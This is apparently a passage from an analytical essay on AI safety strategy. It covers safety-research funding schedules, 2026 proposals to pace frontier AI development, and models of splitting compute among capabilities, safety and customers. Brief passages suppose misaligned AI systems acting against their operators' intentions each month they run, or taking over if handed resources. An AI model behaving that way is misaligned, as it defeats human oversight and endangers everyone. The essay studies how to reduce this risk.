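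The post says the multipliers could be completely wrong, since they come from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey. If the threefold bonus were instead a factor of 0.4, as in the steep S-curve, the share for the years before 2029 would drop from 44 to 9 percent. Greenblatt gives two reasons for a bonus: fewer people will be working on the problem if AI comes soon, and it is easier to target work at a world we already know. The second reason doesn't depend on neglect, because it makes each hour of work more useful wherever the field is on the curve.

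### Why researchers and funders may choose differently

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, but it advises funders to concentrate on scenarios nearer to 2035. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new projects and researchers take time to become useful. Forethought doubts that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars well that quickly.

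The S-curve helps show how large this effect has to be. Suppose that a unit of safety work is worth 3.3 times as much with two years left as with eight, and that success with more time is worth 29 to 54 percent more, as in Forethought's comparison. A dollar aimed at the short case then does more good only if it buys at least 39 to 47 percent as much useful work as a dollar aimed at the long one. An experienced researcher easily meets this threshold, since they can do as much work in an hour in either case. A foundation may fall short if it has to set up an organisation, hire staff and wait for results.

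Funders may also later be able to pay for AI systems that are as good as human researchers and still under control, which they can't do today. They could then expand safety research without recruiting or training anyone. This period might last years if the transition is slower, but it may be too short to use if the transition is fast.

### How quickly to spend

A donor with a fixed fund has to decide how much to spend each year without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. One simple model, from the Effective Altruism Forum, treats all safety donors as a single donor who chooses once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Both the arrival date and the amount of research needed are uncertain. If the research is finished in time, the donor also benefits from any money left over.

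The model's recommended spending is faster when timelines are shorter, but the difference is less dramatic than one might expect. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent of the fund a year, reached within a few decades of that date. If the median is only ten years away, the donors should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

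The rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version that counted only survival, donors spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything at once. Because donors decide once every ten years, a deadline two years away also looks the same in the model as one eight years away. And the model assumes that money turns into research instantly, which Forethought doubts for short timelines.

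Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a more detailed model from 2022. A single funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of their combined result. Under the model, the optimal spending rate during the 2020s is between 5 and 35 percent of the fund a year, depending on the inputs. The modellers estimated that actual spending was no more than 3 percent.

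When safety is hard, the funder in the model spends about 35 percent a year if the median arrival date is 2030, but only about 5 percent if it is 2050. This difference reflects the S-curve, because a funder with more time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with little time has to spend sooner. In some cases with a low chance of success, the funder even saves for a late arrival although it expects an early one, because only a late arrival would give it enough time to make a difference.

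The reported gains are moderate. The best schedule does 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the investment returns, and in most cases 5 to 35 percent better than continuing at the community's actual rate. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the gain with a 2030 median is 38 percent if safety is easy and 12 percent if it is hard. The smaller gain when safety is hard is what one would expect near the bottom of an S-curve.

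A reviewer who examined the model in detail thought its approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole safety budget, but warned that a donor who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond. The reviewer also found that the value of spending after a late warning seemed to depend on whether one counted money in dollars or millions of dollars, and judged the model's errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. The modellers replied that their main results assumed no spending after a warning, so this error did not affect those results.

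Other readers found the recommended rates implausible. One suspected that spending much more would do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for extravagance, or that funders had already run out of good projects. Another found it odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely arrival date. The modellers consider their treatment of research by outsiders the biggest weakness. Their figures are also out of date, because more than half of the wealth they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they took the estimate.

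Neither model settles a more recent dispute about whether donors should save money to spend on AI labour later. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* answers the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argues that donors may get more for their money once AI systems can fully replace human workers. Manifund objects that handing AI systems huge sums to solve alignment comes close to letting them take over. It prefers to spend while people still have some control, and argues that donations now create more things worth funding over the next one to five years. The S-curve supports Manifund's side if grants are needed now to keep the chance of success from falling very low, because saved money is worth little once that chance has fallen to 1 percent.

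### Which work gains and which loses

A person deciding whether to join the field cares about all the work they could do before the deadline, and a shorter deadline leaves less time for it. The table shows one person's total contribution in the running example, where a year's work at the eight-year baseline counts as 1.

| When the work becomes useful | Returns | 8 years left | 4 years left | 2 years left |
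|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Logarithmic | 8 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| At once | m = 1 | 8 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| At once | m = 2 | 8 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| After three years | Logarithmic | 5 | 3.7 | 0 |
| After three years | m = 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| After three years | m = 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |

When time is short, work that takes three years to become useful loses value under every assumption about returns, even logarithmic returns. Whether immediately useful work gains value depends on the assumption, and only logarithmic returns make a two-year career much more valuable than an eight-year one.

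Forethought's examples of slow work include outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques gain the most value when time is short. The Global Priorities Project similarly preferred direct safety work if human-level AI comes soon, and theory and capacity building if it comes later.

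A master's degree falls in between. Multiplier considers someone who could study for two years and then be 40 percent more effective. The degree is clearly worthwhile if they weight each period only by how important its decisions are, but not if work before 2029 also counts three times as much. If that factor were 0.4 instead of 3, the degree would look better than with no adjustment.

People with longer timelines can reasonably keep more of their slow projects going. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) puts the chance that AI will transform the world within five years at about 20 percent, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. A reader who replied to him puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50 percent, which would leave the book only half its expected value. Ord adds that direct work has an extra advantage because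 it is neglected now, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

If success in the early cases is worth 3.3 times as much per unit of work, the book keeps only about 55 percent of its value relative to a project that would pay off in every case, compared with about 91 percent if early success is worth 0.4 times as much. Ord guesses that for people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time.

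## Choosing between more safety research and more time

People who want more safety work done before the deadline can do more each year or try to delay the deadline. Under the date-sensitivity formula, one percent more safety effort raises a steady field's coverage by one percent, while one percent less capabilities spending raises it by η percent. With η between 0.05 and 0.3, the extra safety effort raises coverage 3 to 20 times as much as the spending cut.

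The gap is smaller if extra safety money buys less and less useful work, or if the field is growing and would do most of its work in the final years. As before, let β be the percentage rise in useful work from one percent more safety money. Let a be the percentage rise in total work from one percent more time. A cut in capabilities spending then helps more than an equal percentage rise in the safety budget when

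a × η > β.

The value of a is 1 in a steady field and about 1.75 in a field that grows at g = 0.25 and has five years left. If β is 0.5, the cut is the better choice in the growing field once η exceeds 0.29, which is near the top of the plausible range. If β is 1, η would have to exceed 0.57.

On the earlier estimates for 2025, raising safety spending by one percent would take about $6 million. To raise a steady field's coverage by one percent, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up between 3 and 18 percent of their research spending, or roughly $0.75 billion to $4 billion. The companies would keep that money but lose whatever the research would have produced. Many donors could provide $6 million, but none could pay for such a cut.

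Spending more on safety also has limits. Quadrupling coverage this way would take four times as many capable researchers, or AI systems good enough to replace them, and adding researchers can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. With five years left, ending all growth in capabilities spending would by itself quadruple coverage if progress depends strongly on compute, but would raise it by only about 40 percent if progress depends weakly on compute.

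### Proposals to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI development. Pacing means controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, and it need not involve a complete stop. The AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the United States could impose by itself:

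- A temporary pause: developers use all their compute to serve customers until the government has better rules ready.
- Minimum shares of compute: for example, at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities.
- Older models for AI research: developers may use an AI system in AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
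- A risk limit: outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

Minimum shares are hard to enforce because most research mixes safety with capabilities. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company could still use that compute to improve its products, but its competitors would get the improvements for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant.

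Fixed shares also add most of their time early in the transition, but the AI Futures Project would rather have it late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety. A risk limit could add time when it matters most, but it depends on assessors' judgement, and companies would press them to report low risk estimates. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers a conditional rule. Once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications.

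In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds limits on speed among companies in democracies, and then international coordination.

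At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to investor pressure. If a new generation normally takes six months and researchers can do nothing useful while they wait, a 14-day wait would add 8 percent to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 33 to 49 percent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep working with the previous model.

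Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If every leading developer delayed by six weeks with five years left, the remaining time would rise by 2.3 percent. A safety field with a steady 1,100 people could get the same increase in coverage by hiring about 25 more. With two years left, it would have to hire about 63. Amodei credits the delay with letting Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so six weeks may be worth more to a company that reassigns people than to the field as a whole.

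Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the law to block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning.

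### Dividing one stock of compute

Safety effort and capabilities spending compete for the same chips inside a company, although the coverage formula treats them as separate budgets. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the developer in the model gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI systems better than top human experts.

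Total compute doubles every six months. Under the model's square-root rule for research speed, cutting capabilities compute by one percent lengthens the transition by about 0.31 percent, which corresponds to an η at the top of the earlier range.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of every later model:

danger per month = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing beyond it) × e^(−S).

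Each 0.69 added to S halves the danger. The developer has to keep two promises: the total danger from all leading companies must stay below about 4.9 percent a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Added to the normal 18 months, it allows 30 months for the whole transition.

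Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. The danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times to bring it below the limit. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That is less than the 30 months available, but the developer also has to use some compute to build the more capable models. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of full effort would be too little, and no policy would let the developer keep both promises.

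Gan's main policy is to do safety research first. For a year, the developer puts all its compute into safety and builds nothing more capable. Its compute quadruples during that year, so the normal 18-month path then takes 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The developer can follow that path, reaching every level of capability exactly a year late, and put the other 87.5 percent into safety.

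Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received. They lose all of that value for the first two and a half years, and the five-year figure is low only because services are worth much more afterwards.

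A regulator who knew that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a plan that takes less from customers. The developer would spend seven and a half months on safety, then divide its compute into 21 percent for capabilities, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. The risk would again be 8 percent, but customers would lose only 4.1 percent of their services over five years. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the research.

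The model can also be used to compare extra safety work with extra time. The next table uses Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. The 29 percent follows from the model's equations, and the 40 percent is the judgement Gan used to set that productivity.

| Policy | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, usual safety share | none | 75 percent |
| All of the customers' compute goes to safety | none | 29 percent |
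| Pause at the start, usual safety share | 12 months | 40 percent |
| Pause at the start, capabilities compute goes to safety until it ends | 12 months | 15 percent |
| All compute goes to safety for a year, then all spare compute does | 12 months | 2 percent |

No policy that keeps capabilities on schedule can do better than 29 percent in this model, because reaching 29 percent already takes every chip that capabilities research doesn't need. Time and effort multiply each other, as in e × T, so a year's delay achieves much more when developers use it for safety research.

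### Taking the compute from customers

Few companies would cut off all their customers. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a smaller sacrifice, with customers giving up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the transition, or about two months' worth. If the freed compute goes to safety research, with more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. Capabilities arrive on schedule in both cases. Letting the developer also slow capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point at that budget.

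Early safety work is worth more in this model because it protects every later AI model. Customers also lose less early on, when the developer has less compute and its AI models are weaker.

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research, but taking it from capabilities research delays the end of the transition. When the transition ends, capabilities research no longer needs its share of compute. If customers can use that share at once, they lose a lot from a delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from them and finish on schedule. If they can't, they lose less from a delay, and capabilities research should contribute too. Gan finds that it should also contribute when it starts with more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute. One leading company's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than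 serving paying customers, so slowing capabilities may be the better choice for that company.

### How much rests on judgement

All of these percentages describe scenarios. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are highly uncertain about how fast the transition will be and how hard alignment is. Gan notes that one forecasting group put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

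Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a good system of risk limits could cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause with the usual share of safety research, which implies that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The 8.3 percent figure therefore depends on the 40 percent estimate being right.

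The policy of doing safety research first also relies on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge goes out of date during the transition, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The best time to pause also changes. If the knowledge lasts, a 12-month pause works best at the start. If half of it fades and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to begin is about nine months in. Waiting until then lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27, a small gain for a policy that depends on the developer actually stopping later.

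### Danger from each month and from each advance

Slowing down can also increase the risk. Some danger builds up each month that people run a powerful system, because it has more chances to act against their intentions. Other danger comes from each advance, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. Slower progress means more months of running powerful systems but doesn't reduce the number of advances.

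Suppose a transition takes ten months, each month adds 0.02 of danger, and the advances together add 0.2. The total is 0.4, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If the same advances take 20 months, the total rises to 0.6 and the chance to 45 percent. Slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the extra safety research removes more than a third of this larger total.

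In Gan's scenario, the danger is split equally between the two types. If safety research achieved nothing and the government used minimum shares to stretch the transition from 18 months to 30, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers use much older models for AI research instead would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when the systems are most dangerous to run.

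A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if safety research is useless. The early systems are fairly safe to keep running, and the developer later has so much more compute that it gets through the dangerous levels faster. This kind of catching up is usually an objection to pauses, as it is after a market fall. Here it is a benefit because Gan assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If haste makes each advance riskier, the pause could do harm.

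Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner extend the argument about monthly danger. As Gan describes their 2026 work, faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still isn't safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains a related mechanism in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner. As a society grows richer, it values survival more relative to consumption, so it spends more on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but there may be fewer dangerous years because the safer period arrives sooner.

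That is a good reason not to assume that slower is always safer, but a weaker reason to welcome more capabilities spending when the deadline is only a few years away, because a society needs time to grow rich and change its priorities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single quantity that moves faster or slower, but developers can move compute from capabilities to safety, which changes the direction of progress as well as its speed.

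Other dangers continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons the largest sources of existential risk after superintelligence, and expects a well-aligned superintelligence to help people survive them. On this view, delaying only AI leaves people facing those technologies without a superintelligence's help. Slowing all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones would avoid this problem but be much harder to arrange.

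### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have perhaps 40 years left on average. If superintelligence worked and cured ageing, they might have 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their average life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

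Launching now and never launching are rarely the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research lowers the risk faster than people die of other causes. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19 percent, and another year would lower it by 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is a loss of 2 percentage points.

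| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5 percent | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent | Initial risk 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10 percent | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

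The calculation doesn't always favour speed. Gan assumes that safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger each year. At that rate, with an initial risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's rule would justify waiting three to four years, longer than the year that the American pacing proposals hope to gain. Under the same rule, someone who starts from a 5 percent risk and expects slow safety progress should launch at once. The result, like the value of Gan's promises, depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

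Bostrom counts only people who exist now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and counting them would make a long wait much easier to justify. The case for waiting also depends on attitudes to risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with even moderate risk aversion accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI would make the economy grow.

In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Under that plan, high capabilities spending now is not a mistake, provided that developers stop in time. The AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind before the pause, or might recognise the right time to pause only after more dangerous systems exist.

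### Rivals who do not slow down

A developer that slows down alone gains little time for safety research, because that time runs out when any developer builds a dangerous system. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete stop is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI before democracies do. He proposes combining pacing with limits on chip exports, which would slow rivals too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but he doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify its part in the race.

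The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese AI developers are four to eight months behind American ones. It expects them to take longer than that to catch up if American developers stop, because they learn partly from American models and methods. Racing ahead may also extend the American lead less than it appears to, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. A slowdown that gave these companies time to improve security could leave them with a larger lead at the capability level that matters.

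A slowdown by the United States alone can give safety researchers only about one more year. An international agreement could add many years, perhaps decades, but other countries would have to accept it and find ways to check that everyone complied. It could also leave large amounts of compute unused, which might allow a very fast transition to more capable AI if the agreement collapsed.

Moving compute from customers to safety research avoids most of these problems, because the developer's capabilities still arrive on time and rivals get no chance to overtake it. But the developer loses some of the revenue that pays for its next chips. Donors and researchers outside the companies can add safety work without anyone else's agreement.
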